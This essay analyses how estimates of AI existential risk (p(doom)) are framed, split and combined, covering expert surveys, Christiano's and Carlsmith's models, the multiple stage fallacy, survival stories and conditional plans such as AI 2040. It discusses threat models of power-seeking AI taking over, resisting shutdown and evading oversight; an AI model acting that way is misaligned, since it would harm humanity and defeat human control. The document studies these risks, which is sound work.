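Grace defended the surveys as useful even if their figures are inaccurate. They show that some people who work in AI worry about extinction, contrary to a common assumption. Like Price, she thought that governments have to act on rough guesses, and she preferred those of many fairly well-informed people to the unstated guess of whoever is in charge. Still, she recommended treating the figures as rough estimates and as a reason to study the danger more closely, not as exact numbers to act on. Narayanan and Kapoor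 could accept that some people in AI worry about extinction and still object if a minister quoted the 10% in a speech about restricting AI.

### Controllable tools and uncontrollable agents

A median also doesn't explain why people disagree. To find out, Severin Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with AI expertise for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* He emailed 1,090 people, and about 10% responded. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers, most of whom he reached through the fellowship that supported his study. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale. Despite the paper's title, Field didn't ask them for a probability of doom, so his results concern attitudes to the risk and can't be converted into percentages.

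The answers formed two clusters. People who thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Others thought that advanced AIs would develop drives for self-preservation and control, and that technical researchers should worry about catastrophe. Someone in the first cluster could still give the same p(doom) as someone in the second, if the first thought terrorists might use AI and the second thought governments might stop it in time.

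Field also asked how familiar people were with ideas from safety research. One was *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AIs with very different goals would pursue similar sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Another was *scalable oversight*, meaning methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Among respondents who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn AIs off, against 41% of the rest. (The paper's abstract says that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but that is the share who knew it well or fairly well. About 37% knew at least a little about it.)

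The connection is weaker than these percentages suggest. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion. It is also unclear whether familiarity causes worry or the reverse. Learning about safety research may make people worry, but worried people are also more likely to read it, and some of the people who know it best work in the field.

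Wording affects whether people agree with a statement, as well as the probabilities they give. Field found that 77% of respondents thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 42% thought AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about. These add up to 119%, so at least 19% of respondents agreed with both. They may have been thinking of catastrophes from weaker AI, or they may agree with most statements that sound reasonable. Field counts the 77% as a consensus, but it's unclear which catastrophic risks respondents had in mind.

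He suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it, but his own experiment gives this little support. Respondents read one of four short texts, including a summary of the danger by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and a news article that didn't mention existential risk, and then rated the nine statements again. Their concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. The test was weak because the reading took less than five minutes and only 87 people reached the final third of the survey.

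## Estimates split by outcome, severity and date

In a survey, somebody has already chosen the event to be estimated, but a person asked for their p(doom) in conversation has to choose it themselves. Isaac King's 2024 post, which opened the discussion in *stop talking about p doom*, lists some of the options. The number could be the chance that AI kills us within 5 to 10 years, or within 80 to 200 years. It could also be the chance that AI kills us shortly after AGI arrives, assuming it does, or shortly after superintelligence arrives. King guessed that there were about ten more.

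He thought these events could have very different probabilities and depend on different questions, such as whether language models can lead to AGI at all, whether AGI would quickly turn into superintelligence, and whether superintelligence would be hard to align with human aims. If one person says 2% because they think language models are a dead end, and another says 2% because they think alignment is easy, news of a breakthrough in language models should alarm the first but not the second.

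Some people also count doom from causes other than AI. One of King's commenters gave toy numbers: a 50% chance that humans cause doom with or without AI, a 5% chance that AI causes a doom that people could have avoided, and a 15% chance that AI prevents one. The commenter asked what single number should summarise these. Anyone who asks about doom caused by AI will hear 5%, and may not realise that the speaker thinks AI is three times as likely to prevent doom as to cause it.

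King advised naming the exact event when talking to people who are comfortable with probability, and otherwise saying something like "we're gambling with our lives on an unproven technology". He argued that explicit probabilities are strange to most people, so attaching one to an already strange claim makes both easier to reject. A commenter replied that people could respond to plain words by saying that every technology is risky and we are still alive, which is hard to rebut without probabilities. King said that the other side would then have raised the subject.

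### Losing control and dying

Another commenter wrote a short dialogue to show how the word "doom" misleads. Alice says her p(doom) is 90%, meaning that people will very probably lose power to AI. She isn't particularly worried about AI killing everyone. Bob takes "doom" to mean extinction. He asks why AI would kill everyone, puts his own p(doom) at 5%, and says that building AI is worth the risk. He also thinks people are 95% likely to lose power, but he accepts that. Alice leaves believing that he puts the chance of losing power at 5%.

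| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| People lose power to AI | 90% | 95% |
| AI kills everyone | low | 5% |
| Stated p(doom) | 90% | 5% |

Alice and Bob give probabilities of doom 85 percentage points apart, although they expect nearly the same future and Bob is slightly more pessimistic about control. They disagree mainly about whether a future in which people survive but hold no power is acceptable, which better forecasting can't settle.

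Alice used "doom" correctly by the usual definition of existential catastrophe, and Bob didn't. But that definition is hard to apply. Another participant thought that the definition by Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who introduced the term, would include humanity never expanding beyond the solar system, which few people would call doom. This participant preferred to ask directly about concrete outcomes such as extinction or AI takeover.

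In 2023, Paul Christiano, founder of the AI safety non-profit Alignment Research Center, gave separate probabilities for three outcomes, which *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano’s Doom Model* reproduces with diagrams. In these estimates, "powerful AI" means AI that makes human labour obsolete.

| Outcome | Probability | Components |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% by AI that people build, 7% by smarter AI that those systems build later |
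| Most people die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover, 9% for other reasons, such as more destructive war |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover, 9% mass death without takeover, 15% other ways, such as a permanent dystopia |

The 46% isn't 22 + 20 + 15, because the deaths in a takeover are already part of the 22%. Write $T$ for a takeover and $M$ for the death of most people. Then

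$$P(T \text{ or } M) = P(T) + P(M) - P(T \text{ and } M) = 0.22 + 0.20 - 0.11 = 0.31$$

Christiano's total of 46% includes 15% for other ways of ruining the future. His estimates also imply that he expected about half of all takeovers to leave most people alive for at least the first ten years.

A journalist could have reported Christiano's p(doom) as 20%, 22% or 46%. Even the 46% mixes slightly different events. It is meant to cover the ten years after powerful AI is built, but it includes seven percentage points for a takeover "some day further down the line". When asked about this, Christiano said he thought almost all the takeover risk fell within the ten years and that his views weren't precise enough to draw the distinction.

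Christiano told readers to treat his numbers as having half a significant figure, and said that he might answer 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. Those answers range from 1-to-2 odds to 2-to-1 odds, so the difference between 20% and 22% is not meaningful. The difference between 22% for takeover and 46% for ruin is also small by this standard, but these are estimates of different events, and ruin includes takeover. Christiano was sure that ruin was more likely than takeover, though his estimates of both were imprecise.

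Only the 15% estimate was closely related to Christiano's job, and he recommended against deferring even to that. He accounted for people's efforts to prevent a catastrophe in all his estimates, and thought takeover would be much more likely without them. The estimates are more than three years old, so they are more useful as an example of how to split an estimate than as evidence of what he believes today.

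### Six premises and one product

Another way to split an estimate is to list the steps that lead to a particular catastrophe. Joe Carlsmith did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) for the danger that AI systems seek power for themselves. He considered systems that make and carry out plans, understand what gaining power over people would involve, and outperform the best people at some tasks that confer power, such as research, strategy or persuasion.

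He gave each premise a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones were true. The chain rule of probability then allows him to multiply them. For premises $C_1$ to $C_6$,

$$P(C_1 \text{ and} \dots \text{and } C_6) = P(C_1)\,P(C_2 \mid C_1)\cdots P(C_6 \mid C_1,\dots,C_5)$$

| By 2070 | Probability, given the rows above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
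| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

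Carlsmith's 5% is therefore an estimate for one kind of catastrophe by one date. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. The estimate leaves out catastrophes in which people misuse an AI that obeys them. It also isn't an estimate of extinction, because the fifth premise would be true even if humanity lost power but everyone survived. Alice could accept the chain as it stands, but Bob would reject the sixth premise.

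A critic can use the table to show which premises they dispute. Someone who accepts every estimate except the one for premise 3, and puts that at 80%, gets about 10% overall. Another critic might accept the 14% chance of a trillion-dollar disaster but lower the estimate for premise 5 because they think governments would then shut the technology down. The overall figure still depends on how people respond to the danger, since Carlsmith lowered his estimates for premises 4 and 5 partly to allow for people noticing early failures and acting on them, but a reader can see roughly where that response is counted.

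His total ranged from about 1% to about 40% when he tried low and high values for the premises, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind. He called the 5% a lower bound, because AI could seize power even if some of the six premises were false, and said he would add perhaps a point or two for that. He also suspected that his friends and colleagues, most of whom worried about AI, had influenced him in ways that were hard to correct for.

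### The multiple stage fallacy

Such chains can make almost any event look unlikely if a person splits it into enough steps and gives each a moderate probability. Eliezer Yudkowsky called this error the *multiple stage fallacy*. Nate Soares of MIRI raised the objection in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* He agreed that the risk was at least 5% but thought that figure much too low.

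Soares argued that people who try to sound reasonably uncertain tend to put every step near 50%, so a chain of $n$ steps gives about $1/2^n$. That is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three, and Carlsmith's 5% falls between the two. Soares's own estimates for the three steps of Carlsmith's shorter version were 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. His off-the-cuff figures for the six-step version multiplied to 69%, although his opinion about AI hadn't changed in between.

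The number of steps may have affected Carlsmith's estimate less. His three-step version multiplies 65%, 35% and 20% to get just under 5%, almost the same as his six-step version. This is weak evidence, though, because he wrote the short version after the long one and tried to keep the two consistent.

More steps shouldn't lower the total if each figure really is conditional on the earlier steps. An invented example shows how easily people can underestimate the later ones. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the world is careless about AI. In a careless world each of three safeguards fails with probability 90%, and in a careful world each fails with probability 10%. Looked at separately, every safeguard has a 50% chance of failing, and three halves multiply to 12.5%. The true chance that all three fail is

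$$0.5 \times 0.9^3 + 0.5 \times 0.1^3 = 0.365$$

or nearly three times as much. Once the first safeguard has failed, the world is probably careless, so the chance that the second fails is 82%, and the chance that the third then fails is 89%. A forecaster who writes 50% for every step has ignored what the earlier failures would have taught her.

Carlsmith replied to Soares that some arguments do need many things to happen. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then get struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, you should multiply the probabilities. The skill is in working out how many separate steps an argument has and identifying what connects them. He accepted that the world's general incompetence might be one such connection, and had been thinking of revising premise 5, because a world that suffers a trillion-dollar AI disaster may also be one where AI can take over.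 But he saw no strong reason to expect the difficulty of making AI safe to correlate with how soon it arrives or how well people respond. He adds in his report that a single overall estimate can also hide steps.

Soares also objected that Carlsmith required several things to go wrong but never required several things to go right. If survival instead needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture, with illustrative probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is 22.5% and doom looks likely. Uncertain people thus tend to find whichever outcome they put at the end of a long chain improbable. A forecaster can check for this by writing out both chains. If the two totals don't add up to 100%, she has either made this mistake or left out some possibilities.

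The same argument resumed over the book. The philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed it and listed five things that could prevent catastrophe, each with a probability that assumed the earlier ones had failed:

- nobody ever builds superintelligent agents (10%)
- ordinary training makes them safe (70%)
- researchers find other ways to make them safe (70%)
- people shut them down after a near miss (60%)
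- the AI turns out to be unable to defeat humanity (20%)

The chance that all five fail is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%, which the blogger considered insanely high for such an outcome.

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied that the blogger had committed the fallacy despite explicitly trying to avoid it. Harms argued that ordinary training and other safety methods overlap so much that the list counted some reasons for optimism twice. A single stage covering both would need a 91% chance of success to leave the total unchanged, and someone asked about that stage directly might be less confident. Harms also pointed out that the list leaves out the risk that people use an obedient AI to kill everyone. The blogger had separately put that risk at about 8%, so his 2.6% covers only the smaller part of the catastrophic risk he saw from AI.

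His other example shows the fallacy working in the opposite direction. Suppose someone treats each of the next hundred years as a stage and guesses a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each. The chance of surviving all hundred is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, which makes doom 63% likely. Nobody has a good reason to prefer 99% to 99.9% for the year 2093, but using 99.9% for every year would reduce the probability of doom to about 10%.

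Harms would keep two stages: whether people build superintelligence, and whether things go well if they do. Bentham's Bulldog's figures imply about a 3% risk if people build it, and Harms thinks that anyone who puts this below 5% is overconfident or uninformed. This disagreement is much easier to follow than one spread over five stages. But the second stage combines easy alignment, hard-won alignment and AI too weak to win, so a researcher deciding what to work on would have to split it again.

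### Four ways to survive

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, organise the whole estimate around survival. They think that humanity has four main ways of avoiding destruction:

- **Technical plateau.** Scientific barriers prevent AI from ever becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau.** Humanity bans research that would make AI extremely powerful.
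- **Alignment.** Extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight.** Some powerful AI systems would destroy humanity, but people reliably detect and disable them.

They compare these stories to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in it, because people die only if every layer fails. They calculate p(doom) by multiplying the probabilities that each story fails, given that the ones before it have failed. The table illustrates this with five imaginary people, showing the probability each gives to a story saving humanity if the ones above it haven't.

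| Story | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Ban fan | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Ban | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| P(doom) | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 47.9% | 65.6% |

The strong optimist gives each story nine times the probability that the pessimist does, but the pessimist's p(doom) is 6,561 times higher. Because the differences multiply across stories, two totals can be far apart without a huge disagreement about any one story. The paper's hesitant pessimist gives each story between 5% and 25%. By the paper's method, that person's p(doom) runs from about 32% to 81%, although the paper prints the lower end as 24%.

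Cappelen and colleagues think each story of how humanity survives faces serious problems. Large investments in AI make a plateau less likely, a ban needs rival countries to agree, powerful AI may compete with people for resources, and oversight has to keep working against ever stronger systems. They conclude that the risk is at least 5%. Someone who sees an 80% chance that a plateau or a ban saves humanity would still need at least a 75% chance that alignment or oversight succeeds otherwise to keep the risk to 5%, because 20% × 25% is 5%.

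This challenges anyone whose p(doom) is far below 5%, but it doesn't prove them wrong. A sceptic who is 99% sure of a technical plateau can consistently hold a much lower estimate. Rebutting that sceptic would require showing that 99% is unreasonable, and the paper's reasons for doubting a plateau are stronger over centuries than over decades. The moderate optimist's 6.25% is also just four 50% guesses multiplied together, the kind of result that Soares complained about.

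Because a ban is one of the four stories, the totals depend on both how dangerous AI is and how people are expected to respond. The ban fan gives a ban a 30% chance if there is no technical plateau. If a ban became impossible, this person's p(doom) would rise from 48% to 68%. Harms criticised people who cite a likely ban as a reason to be relaxed.

People who rely on different stories should also want different policies. In one of the paper's scenarios, a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the disaster is averted, nobody bans further research, and a stronger system destroys humanity ten years later. Someone whose main hope is a ban might therefore spend less effort preventing small accidents and more ensuring that any accident leads to a ban. Someone who relies on alignment would rather fund research into AI goals. The paper also suggests that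 treating AI systems as partners could make them less hostile.

### Low by 2030, high by 2100

Of these four estimates, only Carlsmith's has a deadline that someone could mark on a calendar.

| Estimate | What counts as doom | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | AI seeks power and permanently disempowers humanity | 2070 | about 5%, later over 10% |
| Christiano | Humanity irreversibly damages its future | Ten years after powerful AI | 46% |
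| Bentham's Bulldog | Misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone | None | 2.6% |
| Cappelen and colleagues | Extinction, near-extinction or loss of personal autonomy | A few thousand years | at least 5% |

The definitions of doom differ as well. Cappelen and colleagues don't count a future as doom if AI governs people but leaves them free to run their own lives, so they would count some of Christiano's takeovers as survival. To save humanity over thousands of years, a technical plateau has to last through every future attempt to build powerful AI. A reader who expects progress to stall for thirty years could therefore give Carlsmith's first premise a low probability and still doubt that a plateau would be enough.

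Suppose a forecaster thinks powerful AI has a 10% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 90% chance by 2100, and that if it arrives, it has a 30% chance of causing an existential catastrophe soon afterwards. Her p(doom) is then 3% by 2030 and 27% by 2100, so she can consistently call the danger unlikely this decade and alarming this century. A second forecaster may also say 3% by 2030 but only 4% by 2100, because he thinks people will have learned to control AI by then. If an interviewer asks only about 2030, the two will seem to agree. A forecaster's estimates for the same event are consistent as long as the probability never falls as the date gets later.

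The 30% probably shouldn't stay fixed, because the danger may depend on when AGI arrives. Soares expected most of humanity's chance of survival to come from AGI arriving later than he thought, and would have given much better odds if it arrived after 2070. Someone who thinks slow progress would let careless companies and governments catch up could expect a later arrival to be more dangerous.

Adding an estimate for one outcome by a given date can show where two people's views on AI risk differ. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, recently put p(doom) at about 12% and extinction by 2050 at 9% or more on *Doom Debates*. He therefore thought that at least three-quarters of the doom he expected would be extinction by 2050. One listener, whose own figures were 60% for doom and 10% for extinction by 2050, found that share far too high. The listener's p(doom) was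 about five times Buterin's, but their estimates of extinction by 2050 were almost the same. They differed about what happens later and about futures in which people survive but lose control.

A tiny probability with an early deadline is especially hard to interpret. One safety researcher understood a colleague to put the chance that misaligned AGI would kill everyone by 2032 at about one in a million, and suggested four possible reasons for the figure: AGI might not arrive by then; it might arrive without the far stronger AI needed for a takeover; misaligned AI might cause problems without trying to take over; or it might take over and leave some people alive. The researcher asked instead for the probability of a *violent takeover*, in which people die or suffer harm, given that AGI arrives by 2032. More powerful systems could carry out the takeover later. This question removes disagreements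 about when AGI will arrive and whether everyone would die. The researcher thought a successful takeover would probably leave some people alive but would very likely kill billions.

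## Estimates conditional on named policies and development paths

The question about a violent takeover assumes that AGI arrives by 2032, but it doesn't specify what companies and governments are doing at that point. Anyone choosing a policy needs to know that too, and several forecasters now state these conditions in their estimates.

### Five levels of effort

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) described five situations with different levels of political will to deal with *misalignment*, meaning AI systems pursuing aims their developers didn't intend.

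| Plan | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, in strong international cooperation | Spend ten years on safety work while AI advances slowly |
| B | The US government | Secures one to three years for safety work |
| C | The leading AI company | Spends its lead of two to nine months on safety, then quickly hands over to AI systems, perhaps in a makeshift way |
| D | A small team inside a company | Uses a limited share of the company's computing power to reduce the risk |
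| E | Almost nobody | Make little dedicated effort, so the priority is to create political will |

Greenblatt put the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. Each figure is the risk if that plan comes about, so a reader who thinks the international cooperation in Plan A won't happen can still accept the 7%. The overall risk lies somewhere between the two, depending on how likely each plan is. Someone who accepted all of Greenblatt's risk figures but was nearly sure of Plan E would put the overall risk close to 75%.

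He concluded that people should mainly work on making Plans C and D go better, although Plan A is much safer. An invented example shows how that can make sense. Suppose Plan A has a 20% chance of happening and carries a 7% risk. Removing all of that risk would lower the overall risk by 1.4 percentage points. If Plan D has a 40% chance of happening and carries a 40% risk, removing only a tenth of that risk would lower the overall risk by 1.6 points.

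The same arithmetic can also favour political campaigns over research. Moving one percentage point of probability from Plan E to Plan A would lower the overall risk by 0.68 points, so a campaign that moved three points would lower it more than either research programme. The risk figures can't show whether any campaign could do that. The calculation also assumes that political will accounts for the whole 68-point gap between the two plans, which Greenblatt's estimates don't establish.

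### Plan A and the ways it could fail

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, has described its own Plan A in far more detail. The group had become famous for *AI 2027*, a scenario that ends in human extinction or a permanent concentration of power. In *AI 2040*, which it published in July 2026 and calls a recommendation, not a prediction, the US and China agree to slow AI down, delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Each country can check what the other's data centres are doing, and companies publish their research.

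Kokotajlo gave the probabilities that the scenario leaves out when he spoke to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. According to the notes to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he and his co-authors put the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at 5–20%. He put the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if Plan A happens, and compared this to playing Russian roulette with everyone's lives. He thinks people will more likely than not lose control of AI if the present race continues.

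Combining these estimates into a p(doom) requires extra assumptions. If the race were the only alternative to Plan A and carried a risk of exactly 50%, the total would be 43% with a 20% chance of Plan A and 48% with a 5% chance. A fourfold disagreement about the chance of Plan A would then move the total by only five points. But this total isn't Kokotajlo's p(doom), because he put the risk of the race at more than 50%, there are other alternatives (such as a slowdown in the US alone), and a "total catastrophe" may not be the same event as losing control.

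Similar differences make it hard to compare his 15% with Greenblatt's 7%. Greenblatt was estimating takeover by misaligned AI, while Kokotajlo's list of dangers also includes a third world war and a few people seizing power. They also don't define Plan D in exactly the same way, so anyone quoting "the risk under Plan D" would have to specify whose plan they meant. In Lawfare's *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2040*, an August 2026 interview, Kokotajlo described Plan D as the default, in which the US races ahead without slowing down. Greenblatt's Plan D is defined by a small safety team with some computing power, and his Plan E by the lack of one.

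Anyone estimating the risk under a plan also has to specify how well people carry it out. Scott Alexander, who helped write the Plan A scenario, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that America makes only good choices in it, while other countries behave naturally and try to thwart the plan when that suits them. Real governments would make mistakes. Kokotajlo said that people would probably solve the problem of aligning AI with human aims given enough time, but only "if we do Plan A really well". The risk given only that an agreement is signed is presumably higher than the risk if wise leaders carry it out for ten years.

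The researcher Tom Davidson objected that an agreement that collapses could be worse than none. Companies would go on accumulating AI chips during the slowdown, so a race that restarted later would move much faster. He considered a case in which the risk of extinction without the plan is 10%, because a shortage of computing power would have prevented any sudden acceleration. Suppose that in this case the plan cuts the risk to 5% if it holds but raises it to 40% if it breaks down, and that it has a 30% chance of breaking down (these figures are invented). The risk after signing is then

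$$0.7 \times 0.05 + 0.3 \times 0.40 = 0.035 + 0.12 = 0.155$$

or 15.5%. A plan that halves the risk when it works has raised the overall risk by more than half.

Bayesian Investor's *Plan A, by AI-2040* (2026), a mostly favourable review, disputes the premise that speed is a major cause of the danger. The reviewer expects researchers to learn more about alignment every year, so a race that restarted in 2036 would begin with better safety techniques than one in 2028. The AI Futures Project had planned for the agreement breaking down, in which case countries would destroy the data centres they had built since it was made. To make this possible, each country would give its rival control of kill switches or build the data centres in third countries, where an attack is less likely to start a war. The reviewer wasn't sure how to analyse this arrangement, and nobody has tested it.

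Splitting the estimate this way makes it easier to see which figure a piece of news should change. Soon after the scenario came out, about a thousand employees of AI companies signed a petition saying that governments should be able to slow AI development, and Kokotajlo told Lawfare that OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less endorsed it. He found this very encouraging. It's a reason to raise the 5–20%, but it isn't evidence about whether the plan would work, so the 15% should stay the same. He also said that if he were writing the scenario again, he might put serious American regulation before the deal with China. That would change the plan itself, so it could change both figures.

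### What "no effort" means

A forecaster can estimate the risk if nobody tries to reduce it, rather than the risk under a named plan. In 2023, Paul Christiano put the probability that people build AI that takes over at 15%, allowing for the efforts he expected. He said it would be more like 50% with no effort to avoid takeover.

On these figures, people's efforts reduce the risk by 35 percentage points, or 70%. When a reader asked how much would change if every alignment researcher quit the field, Christiano replied that his predictions weren't closely related to any current alignment research. Most of the 35 points must therefore come from work that people hadn't yet done in 2023.

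Christiano then cast doubt on the comparison, because "no effort" didn't seem to him like a fully coherent counterfactual. He said it was hard to talk about "no policy effort whatsoever" or to separate voluntary measures from regulation, and he considered this a serious ambiguity. For example, a company that wants to sell a reliable product has to stop its AI from ignoring instructions, and it's unclear whether that counts as an effort to avoid takeover. In his hypothetical, governments pass no new laws against AI, but developers still sell AI systems to the police and armed forces, who use them to enforce existing law. If "no effort at all" continued indefinitely and nothing else went wrong first, he thought eventual takeover was perhaps 80–90% likely.

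The reader who prompted these answers had put the risk at 95% or more, apparently for the same situation, but later turned out to mean the risk if whatever people try is insufficient. That condition nearly assumes the answer. If "insufficient" means that the measures fail to prevent a catastrophe, the risk is 100% by definition, and the reader left room only for luck. The condition also covers different cases depending on how dangerous AI is. If a small team with a few chips could secretly build superintelligence in a few months, almost any realistic policy would be insufficient, whereas almost none would be if alignment is easy.

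Christiano still thought that the gap between 50% and 95% reflected a real disagreement. He had very little idea how serious the problem would be, and he was unpersuaded by the arguments that takeover is the strong default. He added that someone sure that the problem is real and hard to fix might reasonably double his figures. But the two estimates assume such different conditions that nobody can tell how much of the 45-point gap comes from disagreement about AI.

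### Forecasts that assume full speed

Forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive also depend on people's choices. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project had not been clear whether its dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. Its supporting documents implied that they did, but the forecasters hadn't thought much about it, and some were explicitly assuming the opposite. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) makes all the group's forecasts conditional on AI progressing "as fast as is technically feasible", which the forecasters considered more informative than guessing how likely various slowdowns are.

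The change affects how to read earlier figures. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an *automated coder* had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. A forecaster who stopped allowing for political delay would report an earlier date without having learned anything new about AI. The group says its forecasts became slightly earlier between the two updates, and a reader who wants to know why has to check whether the assumption changed as well as the evidence.

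The condition removes politics from the forecast but leaves much uncertainty about technology. The group's model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. One of the forecasters, Brendan Halstead, thought this too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%, partly because unknown factors might delay progress.

A forecast of this kind is also hard to score. If governments slow AI down, an automated coder that arrives in 2033 won't show that a median of 2028 was wrong, because the forecast didn't cover that case. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were already small departures from full speed. In the meantime, the group can still test its forecasts by comparing events with its earlier scenario. It estimates that events have moved about 70–90% as fast as *AI 2027* predicted, and Kokotajlo calculates that a pace of 75% would put the automated coder in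 mid-2027 and a pace of 60% in early 2028.

People who need a single date can average the conditional dates, weighted by probability, but the result may be useless. In *AI 2040*, superintelligence arrives in 2030 without the deal and in 2040 with it. For someone who gives the deal a 20% chance, the average date is 0.8 × 2030 + 0.2 × 2040, or 2032. Neither scenario has superintelligence arriving in 2032, so a government that prepared for that year would be two years late or eight years early.

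### The least that would be enough

Yudkowsky's alternative to p(doom) is to ask for the minimum policy that would prevent extinction. A conditional estimate gives the risk under a named policy, and this question reverses that by fixing the risk and looking for the policy. Its critics found two inputs missing, the highest risk the questioner will tolerate and a policy that a named body could adopt. With these added, the task is to find the least demanding such policy under which the risk is no higher than the questioner will tolerate.

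The answer can depend heavily on $t$. If the two Plan A figures are taken at face value, Greenblatt's plan passes at a tolerance of 10% and Kokotajlo's doesn't. Both fail at 5%, so anyone who accepted those estimates would have to propose something stricter, such as the near-total halt to AI research that *AI 2040* discusses as Plan S. Bayesian Investor doubts that this would be safer, because it might require intrusive surveillance and would give secret projects a bigger advantage.

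People in the discussion of *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* suggested several values for the missing threshold. One set it at the point where preventing extinction from AI was no longer at or near the top of civilisation's priorities. Another proposed reducing the risk to about the background risk of nuclear war. A third vaguely remembered Yudkowsky saying he would accept any solution that left a 50% chance of doom or less, but couldn't find the source. These thresholds require quite different policies, so the question, like p(doom), depends on a number.

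One participant who did answer the question believed that AGI would soon lead to superintelligence, and that nobody could make superintelligence reliably safe. If AGI would take far more computing power than today's best models, the participant's minimum policy was a permanent worldwide halt, enforced by the US and China under a military treaty. If somebody could build AGI for under $50 million with ideas that fit in a few papers, the participant thought that perhaps no policy would be enough. This answer was more informative than a percentage because a critic would know to start with the cost of building AGI.

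A defender of asking for the minimum policy that would prevent extinction compared it to asking how to fix a door. Someone who answers "replace the broken hinge" has explained what's wrong, and it would be unhelpful to reply that a new hinge only raises the probability that the door will work. The comparison works if the person answering understands the mechanism. A critic replied that predicting the future is vastly harder than fixing doors, and imagined asking in 1875, 1920, 1945 or 2025 for the minimum policy that would stop Germany from invading France in the next fifty years. The critic would rather ask which policies best support peace between the two countries, and how, and saw no virtue in doing the minimum to prevent extinction.

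A further difficulty is that an AI policy may change other risks too. One commenter suggested asking which AI policy would most reduce existential risk overall, and pointed out that someone less worried about AI than about other dangers might answer "do nothing", or even "speed it up". Alexander's essay similarly argues that at some point further delay does more harm than good, because although the risk from AI falls as researchers spend longer on alignment, the chance that a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic happens first keeps growing. He guessed that this point was decades away, not centuries.

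### Why a conditional risk is not an effect

Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of doom at 35% if governments pause AI development and 32% if they don't. She may still believe that a pause would cut the risk in half, though her estimates seem to imply that it would raise the risk slightly.

Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to make safe, and nobody knows which. Without a pause, the risk of doom is 80% if it's hard and 10% if it's easy. A pause halves both, to 40% and 5%. Governments pause in 60% of hard worlds but only 10% of easy ones, because systems that are hard to control cause more alarming incidents. The table shows how many of 2,000 such worlds end in doom.

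| | Governments pause | Governments don't pause |
|---|---|---|
| AI is hard to make safe (1,000 worlds) | 240 of 600 | 320 of 400 |
| AI is easy to make safe (1,000 worlds) | 5 of 100 | 90 of 900 |
| All worlds | 245 of 700 (35%) | 410 of 1,300 (about 32%) |

A pause halves the risk in each of the first two rows but appears to raise it in the bottom row. Of the 700 worlds with a pause, 600 are hard, compared with 400 of the 1,300 without one. Learning that governments have paused raises the estimated risk, because it suggests that they have seen something frightening. Statisticians call such a reversal *Simpson's paradox*.

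To find the effect of a pause, the forecaster has to keep the mixture of hard and easy worlds the same while changing only the policy. In symbols, with $w$ for the kind of world,

$$P(D \mid \text{pause}) = \sum_w P(w \mid \text{pause})\,P(D \mid \text{pause}, w)$$

$$P(D \mid do(\text{pause})) = \sum_w P(w)\,P(D \mid \text{pause}, w)$$

The first line is the ordinary conditional probability, and gives 35%. In the second, *do* means that somebody imposes the pause whether the case is hard or easy. This line weights the two cases equally and gives 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.05, or 22.5%. The same calculation without a pause gives 45%. The pause would therefore reduce risk by 22.5 percentage points, even though the ordinary conditional probability is about three points higher with a pause than without one.

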